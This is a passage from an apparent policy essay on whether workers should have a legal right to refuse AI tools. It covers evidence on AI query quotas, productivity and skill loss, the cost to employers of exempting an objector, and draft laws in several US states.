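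On 31 March the chief executive's office ordered about 5,000 employees to submit at least 200 queries a month to an AI assistant. *The Double-Edged Sword of Mandatory AI Adoption* (Gong, Li and Pu, 2026) reports that employees who fell below 180 received a warning the first time and a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay, for repeated failure. By the end of June, 59.1% of employees had tried the assistant. The order probably explains most of that rise, but it applied to every branch at once, so nobody can tell how many would have tried the assistant anyway.

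The company's logs recorded the text of every query. Among employees who used the assistant in a given month, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and 95% submitted no more than 220. Employees also rushed at the end of the month, when each workday accounted for 7–8% of the month's queries, compared with about 3% in the first half. The researchers found that 31% of queries either repeated an earlier one word for word or had nothing to do with work. They used a language model to judge whether each query related to the employee's job, and checked its judgments against those of three people on 1,000 queries.

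In July, after branches complained that 200 queries took too much time, headquarters cut the target to 100. It announced the change in a memo, which some branches treated as a guideline. Nineteen branches switched that month and eight more by December, but 15 enforced the old target for the rest of the year.

This muddle gave the researchers something close to an experiment. They compared employees in branches that had switched with those in branches that had not, over the same months, and adjusted for each person's usual level of use. The two groups of branches had similar staff and similar earlier use of the assistant, and their trends had matched before the switch.

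The lower target cut each employee's queries by about 29 a month, or 30%. Repeated and off-task queries accounted for about 90% of the fall. The number of useful queries hardly changed, and the number most relevant to the employee's job rose by about 11 a month. Employees who had tried the assistant before it became compulsory cut back more than others, so willing users had been padding their counts too.

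The company had individual sales figures for just over 500 sales staff in eight branches. Their sales rose by 7% when the target fell, with a margin of error from about 1% to 14%. Spending less time on pointless queries seems to explain only a small part of this rise. Gong and colleagues found that 100 extra repeated or off-task queries went with about 2.5% lower sales. The sales staff dropped about 28 such queries a month, which at that rate would raise sales by only 0.7%. A calmer end to the month, when salespeople may be trying to close deals, could explain some of the rest. The true effect may also be near the 1% end of the range.

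### What the quota shows about refusers

The study is strong evidence against quotas that count queries. A salesperson could meet MedTech's monthly quota by pasting in the same question 200 times, but not by asking 40 good questions. A firm that fined only the salesperson who asked good questions would have trouble claiming it was protecting productivity.

The study does not show that refusing AI is harmless. Every branch kept some target, so the researchers could compare 200 queries with 100 but not with none. An extra 100 work-related queries went with about 1.8% higher sales, which supports an employer that wants its staff to use the assistant well. But this is a correlation, and better salespeople may ask better questions.

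About 40% of the employees had not submitted a query by the end of June, three months after the order. Some may have objected to AI. Others may have had no use for it, or may have preferred a fine of 2% of a month's pay to typing 200 queries. The researchers had no information about their reasons, or about the output of those outside sales. Yet these are the employees a law protecting refusal would cover.

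### Who gains from AI assistants

The newest trial is METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to make a program run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6. Nobody worked without AI, so the trial does not measure how far behind a worker who refuses AI would be, but it suggests that her colleagues could nearly double their speed on some tasks by changing models.

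A study of Microsoft engineers offers better evidence on ordinary work. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) covers January to April 2026, after the company made two coding agents widely available. These assistants can carry out a programming task in many steps. Engineers who adopted them merged about 24% more pull requests (batches of changes submitted for colleagues to approve) than they otherwise would have. The gain lasted throughout the study and was largest among junior engineers and senior managers.

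Microsoft's engineers chose whether to adopt the agents, and those who expected to benefit most probably adopted them first. The researchers also work for Microsoft, which sells one of the two agents. But the study shows that a firm can spread a tool without a quota. The odds that an engineer tried the Copilot agent were about three times as high when more than a quarter of the colleagues under the same senior manager were using it as when none were.

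Merging more code can create work for other people. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, the analytics firm Faros AI tracked 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 their individual gains had persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had grown several times faster. An employer may be right that a worker who refuses AI leaves more work for her colleagues, but a careless user of AI does too.

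The gains from AI in office work depend partly on education. Gálvez and Lombardi (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults a business problem and let a random subset use AI. AI improved performance at every level of education, but less educated people gained substantially more.

METR's best-known result, now mainly of historical interest, is that in early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. When it repeated the experiment with newer tools, starting that August, ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI and 47 new ones took 4% less (METR, 2026). Both estimates were uncertain enough that the true effect could have been zero. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated an average speed-up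 of 6%, and 25% for the developer who gained most.

METR thinks the real gain was larger, because the people and tasks that would have benefited most were missing from the data. The experiment required developers to do about half of their tasks without AI, and a growing number refused to take part, even for $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of the participants held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it, and another compared working that way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. An at-will developer who ignored a ban on AI would have no more legal protection than one who refused to use it.

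The largest trial in customer service is older, although Ni, Wang and colleagues revised their paper on it, *Generative AI in Action*, in November 2026. In early 2024, the Chinese online retailer Alibaba randomly gave about half of 5,940 recently hired agents an AI assistant that suggested replies. Access to it shortened chats by only 1.1% and raised customers' ratings by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. It did not change how often customers came back with the same problem.

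The effects varied widely between agents. The assistant raised ratings by 0.81 points for the fifth of agents with the lowest earlier ratings, but lowered them by 0.28 points for the best-rated fifth, and slightly more of the latter group's customers returned with the same problem. The best agents seem to have used the time they saved to handle more chats at once, and they left customers waiting.

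The gain for the weakest agents looks too large. It almost equals the raw 0.80-point rise in their ratings, which would mean that similar agents without the assistant did not improve, though people usually recover somewhat after a bad month without help. Today's models are also much better than those of early 2024. But if even part of the loss among the best agents was real, requiring everyone to use the assistant would have made Alibaba's best service worse. The agents were free to ignore the suggestions, and 17.9% of those with access never used one.

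### What learners lose

Output figures leave out the harm that AI use can do to workers who are still learning. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a software library that was new to them, as engineers often have to do at work. Half could use an AI assistant, and the researchers told everyone to finish as fast as possible. All the programmers then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

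Programmers who asked the assistant to explain concepts, or questioned it about the code it had written, averaged 65% or more on the quiz, while those who handed over the coding or the debugging averaged below 40%. The groups were small and the programmers chose their own methods, so the more curious ones may simply have learned more. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, an old model, but a better one would probably make it even easier to finish the tasks without understanding them.

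Other experiments found similar effects outside programming. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people solved fraction problems, and those who had AI help on some of them did worse and gave up more readily once it was removed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, describes a trial with about a thousand high-school students in which a chatbot raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam by 17%. In another trial in the review, people who practised empathic conversation themselves while AI gave them feedback improved greatly.

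The harm therefore seems to come from letting AI do the part that the learner needs to practise. This matters to employers because someone has to check the assistant's work, and the programmers who had relied on it were worst at finding errors. A junior engineer who wants to write her own code for her first six months has a business argument for refusing AI, much as hospitals have one for doing some colonoscopies without it. The argument is weaker for a senior engineer who already has the skills, although hers may also fade.

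### Why an average does not settle one case

The 24% productivity gain that a manager might cite to an engineer who refuses AI comes from people who chose to adopt it, so she might gain more or less. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) reports an experiment in which people studied a technical subject with or without AI. Those with AI did better on average, but people who were poor at questioning the model and checking its answers gained little or did worse. Neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who would benefit, so a manager could not tell from an engineer's CV whether AI would help her.

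Her output without AI also matters. Suppose a typical engineer at her firm produces 100 units of work a month by hand and 124 with the assistant, while she produces 130 by hand. She already does more than a typical colleague who uses AI. Her manager could reply that she might produce 161 with the assistant, so the firm loses 31 units a month by excusing her.

Both comparisons are reasonable, but for different purposes. Her colleagues' output is the fairer benchmark when the firm decides whether to discipline her, because employers normally hold staff to a common standard and do not dismiss someone who exceeds it for falling short of her own potential. The 31 units matter when the firm calculates what an exemption costs, if it can show that she would have produced them.

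### Judging results

An employer that judges results has less reason to care which tools its staff use. If the standard is 110 units a month, the engineer who produces 130 by hand meets it. If another produces only 90 by hand, the firm can cut her bonus or dismiss her without mentioning AI. Colleagues have less reason to complain that they are making up for her preference, because her pay reflects what she produces. The firm also stops paying for queries made only to meet a quota. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* reports that Uber used up its AI budget in four months, and that Uber and Amazon found that using more tokens did not mean getting more done.

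Firms count queries partly because results are hard to measure. A lawyer's bad advice may not come to light for years. Workers can also game measures of output. For example, an engineer judged on merged pull requests can split one change into five. Such measures can also reward the wrong work. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) asked how much more value they created with AI instead of how much faster they worked. With AI, a worker may spend an hour on a dashboard that would have taken days by hand, but if she would never otherwise have built it, the firm has not gained days of useful work.

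A worker's results also don't show how her refusal affects a shared system. Suppose a support team records every customer's problem through an AI assistant, which then searches those records to answer the team's questions. An agent who keeps her own notes might close as many cases as anyone else, but her colleagues would find nothing about her customers. Her employer would have a good reason to require her to record problems through the assistant, but it could meet most of the need by asking her to type her notes into the shared records herself.

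An employer may also want staff to try a tool for long enough to judge it. Many MedTech employees did so only after the order. A trial of a few weeks is much less of a burden on a worker than a permanent quota. It would suit someone who doubts that AI is useful, but not David Durman, the university administrator who objects to using it at all.

### What it costs to excuse one engineer

Suppose again that an engineer costs her employer $200,000 a year, but that engineers who use AI produce 24% more than she does without it, or 124 units for every 100 of hers. To replace the missing 24 units, the employer has to buy more work from people who use AI, which costs 24/124 of $200,000, or about $38,700 a year. In general, if the productivity gap is *g*, the cost is $200,000 × *g*/(1 + *g*). Dividing that cost by total payroll gives the relative burden on a team of ten or a firm of a thousand.

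| Productivity gap | Cost per year | Share of payroll, 10 engineers | Share of payroll, 1,000 engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% (about four hours saved a week) | $20,000 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 24% (the Microsoft estimate) | $38,700 | 1.9% | 0.02% |
| 100% (AI doubles output) | $100,000 | 5.0% | 0.05% |
| 300% (AI quadruples output) | $150,000 | 7.5% | 0.08% |

No court has said what share of payroll would make the cost of an exemption substantial. If the threshold were 2%, a firm of ten would reach it by excusing one engineer at a gap of 25%, almost exactly the Microsoft estimate. If the threshold were 5%, the firm would reach it only if AI doubled output. A firm of a thousand could not reach either threshold by excusing one engineer, because her whole salary is 0.1% of its payroll. To reach 2%, it would have to excuse about 100 engineers at a gap of 24%, or 40 if AI doubled output.

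A large firm's main concern is therefore the number of requests. If the right were open to anyone with an ethical objection, a firm with a thousand employees could receive dozens.

Title VII doesn't cover a company with only ten employees, though some state laws do. More often the ten engineers are a team inside a larger firm, and the manager may get no extra money to replace the lost work. In that case the nine colleagues have to do it. Each of them works about 50 more minutes a week if the gap is 24%, and more than two extra hours if AI doubles output. They could fairly complain, but the firm could prevent this by paying the $38,700 for replacement work.

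These estimates could be too high because they don't subtract what the firm would have spent on the engineer's own use of AI. If that is $10,000 a year, excusing her costs $28,700. But the estimates could be too low if the firm can't find someone else to do the work. If it then misses a deadline for a contract worth millions, excusing her could cost far more than her salary.

The engineer could also offer to accept lower pay. With a productivity gap of 24%, a pay cut of about 19% would leave the firm no worse off, provided it can replace the missing work. Some people who refuse AI on principle might accept that, and it would answer most of the productivity argument. But it would be a large penalty for someone who had done the same job well without AI for years.

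## How a law protecting refusal could be drafted

An engineer who offers to take a pay cut so she can keep writing her own code is bargaining without a legal right to refuse AI. A legislature could create that right, but it would have to decide what counts as refusing AI and what an employer may still do to someone who refuses. California lawmakers tried to do this for teachers with a 2026 bill.

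### The off switch in California schools

Assembly member Al Muratsuchi wrote AB 2148, and the teachers' union CFT sponsored it. The text in CalMatters' *AB 2148* (2026) shows that the original bill would have let staff at public schools and colleges refuse "any form of educational technology" without giving a reason. Employers could not have dismissed, disciplined, transferred or otherwise punished them for refusing. Schools could have introduced a program only if staff could "quickly and easily turn off, pause, or otherwise refuse to use" it.

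The union argued that schools installed software without asking staff, and that some of it put AI-generated nonsense into test questions. But the bill's definition of educational technology also covered ordinary programs for attendance, grades and messages to parents. The California Assembly Committee on Education's staff analysis, *AB 2148* (2026), pointed out that many spellcheckers now use AI, that the definition might include security cameras, and that some disabled pupils need software under their education plans. A group representing small school districts said the bill would make basic school functions "legally unenforceable".

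In April the committee approved the bill on condition that Muratsuchi remove the refusal clause. The rest of the bill passed with no votes against, and Newsom signed it on 30 June. The law requires only that school employees and contractors be human beings.

Nearly all these objections were to the clause's breadth. It had no exceptions and gave schools no defence, so a teacher could have refused to record attendance. A clause limited to AI that plans lessons or marks essays would have avoided the problem with the cameras and most of the others. The committee did not try one, partly because a state working group was due to publish guidance on AI in schools that summer.

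### What the drafters have to settle

Legislators have focused mostly on people who reject AI output. Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, sorts American bills that keep a person involved in AI decisions into four types. The type that gives workers the most control lets them reject or override a system's recommendations. None of the four protects workers who refuse to use the tool at all.

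Rhode Island's *H 7767*, a bill introduced in February 2026, would protect three of the four kinds of refusal. An employee could refuse to follow AI output if her job involves independent judgment or requires a licence. She would first have to tell her employer that the output might cause harm, break the law or defeat the employer's own goals, and could refuse only if the employer did not correct it. She would also have to believe in good faith, based on her training or experience, that following it would do harm. The bill joins an emergency condition to the other conditions with "or", so a court would have to decide whether an emergency excuses her only from giving notice or from all of them.

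The bill also protects workers who refuse monitoring that they believe in good faith to be illegal under the bill, so they would not lose their jobs over an honest mistake. It bars employers from requiring workers to have data-collecting or data-transmitting devices in their bodies, clothing or accessories. According to BillTrack50 (2026), a Senate version has the same protection for refusing harmful output. Neither bill appears to have passed.

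Michigan's RAISE Act, also introduced in February, has fewer conditions. Its sponsor says it would stop employers from punishing anyone for "ignoring or disagreeing with" an AI model (Michigan House Democrats, 2026). Read literally, that could cover a nurse who never looks at the sepsis score.

A law can protect people for not using AI in general, or only for refusing a particular instruction to use it. The difference matters most in hiring. An applicant who tells an interviewer that she writes all her own code has not refused an instruction, so a law about refusals would let the company reject her. Montana's vaccination statute, which protects people for their status, also covers job applicants. But a law that protects a status usually protects people on both sides of it. If a law protected people for their "AI use", a newspaper could not discipline a reporter who had a chatbot write her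 stories. To avoid this, the drafters would have to protect only people who don't use AI.

Requiring workers to give a reason for refusing would reduce the number of claims, but it would also favour people who know which words to use, as religious exemptions already do, and force others to disclose private matters. The Australian Council of Trade Unions has proposed letting workers refuse AI that is not in the public interest, according to The Australian Financial Review's *ACTU Advocates for Workers' Right to Refuse AI Use* (2025). Pick & Scroll News described the right as covering work where misuse could cause serious harm, such as health care. Under a public-interest test, a nurse could not know whether the law protected her until a tribunal had ruled, and by then she might have lost her job.

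Dismissal is the easiest penalty to forbid, but a manager can also punish a worker for refusing by marking her down in a review, passing her over for promotion or giving her the dullest work. Khan notes that an early version of California's SB 1011, a bill on critical infrastructure, would have barred performance metrics that might pressure workers into accepting AI recommendations. Drafters could adapt that idea to AI tools by forbidding employers to score workers on their use of the tools, while still allowing them to score results.

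Employers will want an exception for jobs in which using AI is an essential function, and the drafters would have to stop them from qualifying for it by editing job descriptions. The Rhode Island bill defines essential functions by the duties people have actually performed, including the time they spend on each, and does not accept a job description alone as proof. The bill uses this definition only to limit monitoring, but it would also suit a law on refusing tools. It would not help for long, because once a firm's engineers have spent a year directing coding assistants, that work is one of the duties they have actually performed.

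The law must also say who decides disputes. Newsom vetoed AB 2575 because it would have brought clinical questions to the Labor Commissioner. A law on office tools would raise few such questions, since the usual dispute would be over how much hardship excusing a worker would cause the employer, and courts already judge that in religious and disability cases. The burden of proof should depend on who has the evidence. The worker can show that she refused and that her manager knew. The employer has the usage logs, output figures and everyone else's reviews, so it should have to prove the hardship of excusing her, or that it would have penalised her anyway.

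### Four models

Most of these choices come in sets, because each existing law on refusal combines a rule, a test for the worker and a defence for the employer.

| Model | The rule | What the worker must show | The employer's defence | Closest example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on compulsion | Employers may not require the tool, device or monitoring | The employer required it | A listed exception, such as safety | Washington's microchip law |
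| Protected characteristic | Employers may not treat people worse for not using AI | Her not using AI was a reason for the treatment | It judged her work, or a listed exception applies | Montana's vaccination law |
| Protected act | Employers may not punish a refusal that meets set conditions | She met the conditions | It would have done the same anyway | Rhode Island's bill |
| Duty to accommodate | Employers must excuse objectors where they reasonably can | A sincere objection that conflicts with her job | Undue hardship | Title VII |

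Three examples show how much the choice of legal model matters. A programmer writes code by hand, though her company, which has 1,000 engineers, requires daily use of a coding assistant and pays daily users a $5,000 bonus. She produces 100 units of work a month, above the company's minimum of 95 but below her colleagues' average of 124. A lorry driver tapes over a camera that monitors his eyes for signs of sleep and sends clips to his manager. An analyst declines to wear a headset that passes a weak current through the scalp, though her employer, an investment firm, wants staff to wear it in busy weeks.

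| | Programmer | Driver | Analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on compulsion | Keeps her job, may lose the bonus | Loses if there is a safety exception | Keeps her job, may lose a bonus |
| Protected characteristic | Keeps her job and the bonus | Probably loses | Keeps her job and any bonus |
| Protected act | Not protected | Protected only against illegal filming | Not protected without a specific clause |
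| Duty to accommodate | Protected, at a firm this size | Might get an alarm that sends no clips | Protected if the law accepts her reason |

A ban on compulsion or a protected characteristic would protect the programmer only while she meets the company's minimum output. Once most engineers can produce 115 units, the company could make that the minimum and dismiss her for missing it. A legislature could let her challenge the new target for its disparate impact on people who don't use AI, but Congress left such claims out of the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act. Employers would fight hard to keep them out of this law too, because almost any productivity target could end up in court.

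A duty to accommodate could cover the target itself if the law treated it as something an employer may have to adjust. If the 24% gap applied to her, excusing her would cost about $38,700 a year, so a company of that size could probably claim hardship only if dozens of colleagues also asked to be excused.

The driver would probably lose under a ban, because legislators would almost certainly make an exception for safety. A protected characteristic would also suit him badly, since he objects to one camera and may not object to AI in general. The protected-act model could help him, depending on when he taped over the camera. Many long-distance drivers sleep in their cabs, and the Rhode Island bill forbids monitoring people who are off duty. If the camera kept recording after he parked for the night, he could reasonably cover it until morning.

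The good-faith rule could protect a dangerous refusal, such as a driver covering an eyelid-tracking camera at 60 miles an hour. The bill bans monitoring tools that use facial recognition, and the driver might honestly believe that the ban applies to the camera's software, although it may not identify anyone. The drafters should require a driver in that position to object first and leave the camera on and uncovered until someone has ruled on the objection.

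A ban suits the analyst best. Her firm would lose almost nothing, because stimulation does so little for healthy people. She would also not have to explain her refusal, and nobody should have to justify declining electrical brain stimulation. According to *Prefrontal electrical stimulation in non-depressed reduces levels of reported negative affects*, Imogen Goold and Hannah Maslen have argued that English law would not hold a surgeon liable for refusing a drug that kept her alert through a long operation. They rely partly on the strong presumption that people control what happens to their bodies.

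A narrowly worded ban could leave gaps. Rhode Island's bill covers only wearable devices that collect or transmit data, so it would not cover a headset that only delivers an electric current. A ban on requiring such headsets would also let employers pay wearers more, unless the legislature protected the pay of workers who refuse, as Indiana's implant law does. Jacob Appel's proposal in *When the boss turns pusher* is closer to a protected characteristic and would cover bonuses for wearers.

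### Arguments for a general right

Some people want every worker to have a right to refuse, whatever their occupation or beliefs. Da Ros (2026), in *The Right to Refuse AI*, argues that a pluralist legal system should recognise a right to dissent from AI, especially on ethical or professional grounds. The motives she considers are protecting the environment, human dignity in care and freedom of thought. None of these depends on religion, so her approach would cover the engineer whose letter about the climate an American employer may now treat as a policy opinion.

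Julian Savulescu and others have called conscientious objection in medicine "a door to a Pandora's box of idiosyncratic, bigoted, discriminatory medicine", according to BioEdge's *The unsettled status of conscientious objection in the UK* (2025), which adds that few people share the view. Helfrich and Bertino (2025) argue more moderately, in *The 2025 Tennessee Medical Ethics Defense Act is leading to unethical healthcare*, that a health worker's moral objection should never stop a patient from getting necessary care. Those refusals are harmful because a patient may go without treatment, whereas a customer still gets a program if an engineer writes it by hand. A legislature could end the right to refuse AI where refusal would leave someone else without a product or treatment. That would exclude a radiologist who finds fewer cancers without AI, since some patients would go untreated.

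Supporters also argue that workers cannot protect themselves by bargaining. In its project on "unequal power", the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, rejects the assumption that employers and employees negotiate as equals, which it finds in much of American law. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) adds that a worker on her own rarely has the expertise to challenge a complex system. An engineer who objects to a mandate usually can't see the data behind it, and resigning does not help if other firms have the same rule.

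The weak point in this argument is that workers with little power may be afraid to use the right. *The Illusory Normativity of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025) criticizes California's right to opt out of AI-driven decisions on these grounds. Workers who use it may look as if they are resisting technology, so many never do. Refusing a coding assistant would be even more conspicuous, because a manager would notice it every day. This is a reason to have unions enforce the right, as the screenwriters' Guild does, and to prefer rules that protect people who have not spoken up.

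A third argument is that refusers keep skills that others lose. A firm has little reason to pay for those skills, because an engineer who stays in practice can take them to a competitor. The public may still need people who can work unaided when a system fails. As with colonoscopy, though, regular practice for everyone would preserve these skills more reliably than a right to refuse. Governments could require such practice in dangerous jobs, much as airline pilots practise flying by hand in simulators.

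### Arguments against it

*Automation Rights* (Lobel 2024) argues for a duty to deploy AI when it outperforms people, because in some high-stakes situations not using it would do too much harm. A hospital with that duty could hardly excuse a radiologist who refused to use the AI. Because the argument depends on the tool being better and the stakes being high, it justifies exempting cancer screening from a right to refuse AI, but it has little bearing on whether an analyst may write her own summaries.

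Refusal can also be unfair to other people. Colleagues may have to make up the work, and the small school districts warned that pupils whose teachers opted out might get their grades late or miss materials. A law can reduce this unfairness by protecting a worker's choice of method without changing her duties. A teacher who refuses AI marking would still have to return essays by the same deadline.

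That solution fails if the AI platform is the only place to enter the marks, and such tools are becoming harder to avoid. In the blog post *The Right Against AI*, codingutopia favours a right to opt out but concedes that Google has built its Gemini model into its products and that workers may have no way to check that they have really opted out. Lawmakers have proposed opposite solutions. A 2024 California bill on algorithmic discrimination would have let people opt out of AI decisions only where this was "technically feasible", which would have rewarded employers for buying software without an off switch. AB 2148 would have banned software without an off switch from schools, including programs they already depended on.

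A narrow definition works better than either. The screenwriters' clause covers only generative AI that produces literary material, so it clearly excludes spellcheckers. A general law could similarly cover AI that drafts or decides something the worker is responsible for, and leave out features that run in the background.

Some workers would abuse the right. An employee who expects a bad review might falsely claim to object to AI, then call the review retaliation. The law could require workers to object before anyone criticises their work, and could hold them to the ordinary output standards so that refusing never reduces their workload. Both rules would make false objections less useful without requiring anyone to judge a worker's sincerity.

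Employers' lawyers worry most about lawsuits. The American Privacy Rights Act, a bipartisan federal proposal that did not pass, would have let workers opt out of AI in important decisions such as hiring and promotion, and sue employers that ignored their choice. Fisher Phillips' *Big Workplace AI Implications Buried in Groundbreaking Data Privacy Proposal* (2024) questioned whether one person's opt-out could force an employer to scrap a system that analyses thousands of records, and whether mass opt-outs would defeat the system's purpose. The firm, which represents employers, also expected lawyers to sue during the two years regulators would have been given to issue guidance.

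The proposal concerned decisions about workers, but a right to refuse AI tools would raise the same problems. Legislators could publish the guidance before the law takes effect and exempt small firms, as the federal proposal did for those with annual revenue of up to $40 million. Abolishing lawsuits would go too far. Lawmakers removed workers' right to sue from AB 1883, California's ban on emotion recognition at work, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*, and the law's maximum penalty is only $500 per violation. If a refusal law had the same penalty, a company that saved $38,700 a year by replacing the programmer would recover the fine in less than a week.

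### Lighter measures

A legislature that rejects a right to refuse could still soften mandates, for example by requiring employers to give notice before they adopt AI tools. Newsom vetoed a bill that would have made public employers give unions 45 days' notice before buying or introducing AI that affects their members, according to *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026). He signed SB 951, which gives workers more information about layoffs caused by AI (California Federation of Labor Unions, 2026). Staff who get notice before a purchase can object while the employer can still buy something else, but notice of a layoff comes too late for that.

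Australian unions want to make employers reach an agreement with their staff before introducing AI, rather than just give notice. Under the plan described in *Unions seek enforceable agreements on the use of AI* (2025), published by the nurses' union ANMF, the agreement would have to cover job security, retraining, privacy and how the employer uses the technology. Staff could bargain to include a right to decline AI. Retraining would help workers who avoid AI because they feel unprepared, but not those who think using it is wrong.

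A trial period could have two parts. The employer could require workers to use the assistant for three months, without scoring their use, and then give an objector three months to show that she meets the standard without it. This would measure how much the assistant changes her own performance, which an average from another company cannot do. She would have an incentive to work slowly while using the assistant, so the results would need some interpretation.

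The law could make mandates more expensive for employers by requiring severance pay for workers who leave rather than use AI. At two weeks' pay per year worked, an engineer who earned $150,000 and had six years of service would get about $34,600. Her employer would compare that, plus the cost of replacing her, with the cost of excusing her. If excusing her cost $38,700 a year, the firm would probably pay her to leave. If the assistant saved her only two hours a week, excusing her would cost about $10,000 a year, and the firm might well let her stay. To deter claims from people who were planning to resign anyway, the law could require workers to claim within a month or two of the mandate.

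The cheapest measure would bar states from treating a sincere refusal to use AI as misconduct when they decide unemployment claims. The Supreme Court already protects benefits for people who leave work for religious reasons, as Eddie Thomas did. Extending that protection to secular objections would give workers a few months of income and slightly raise employers' payroll taxes. Employers could still choose their tools and dismiss people who refused to use them. A similar rule for vaccines might have helped Bob Nevens, one of the Houston hospital workers.
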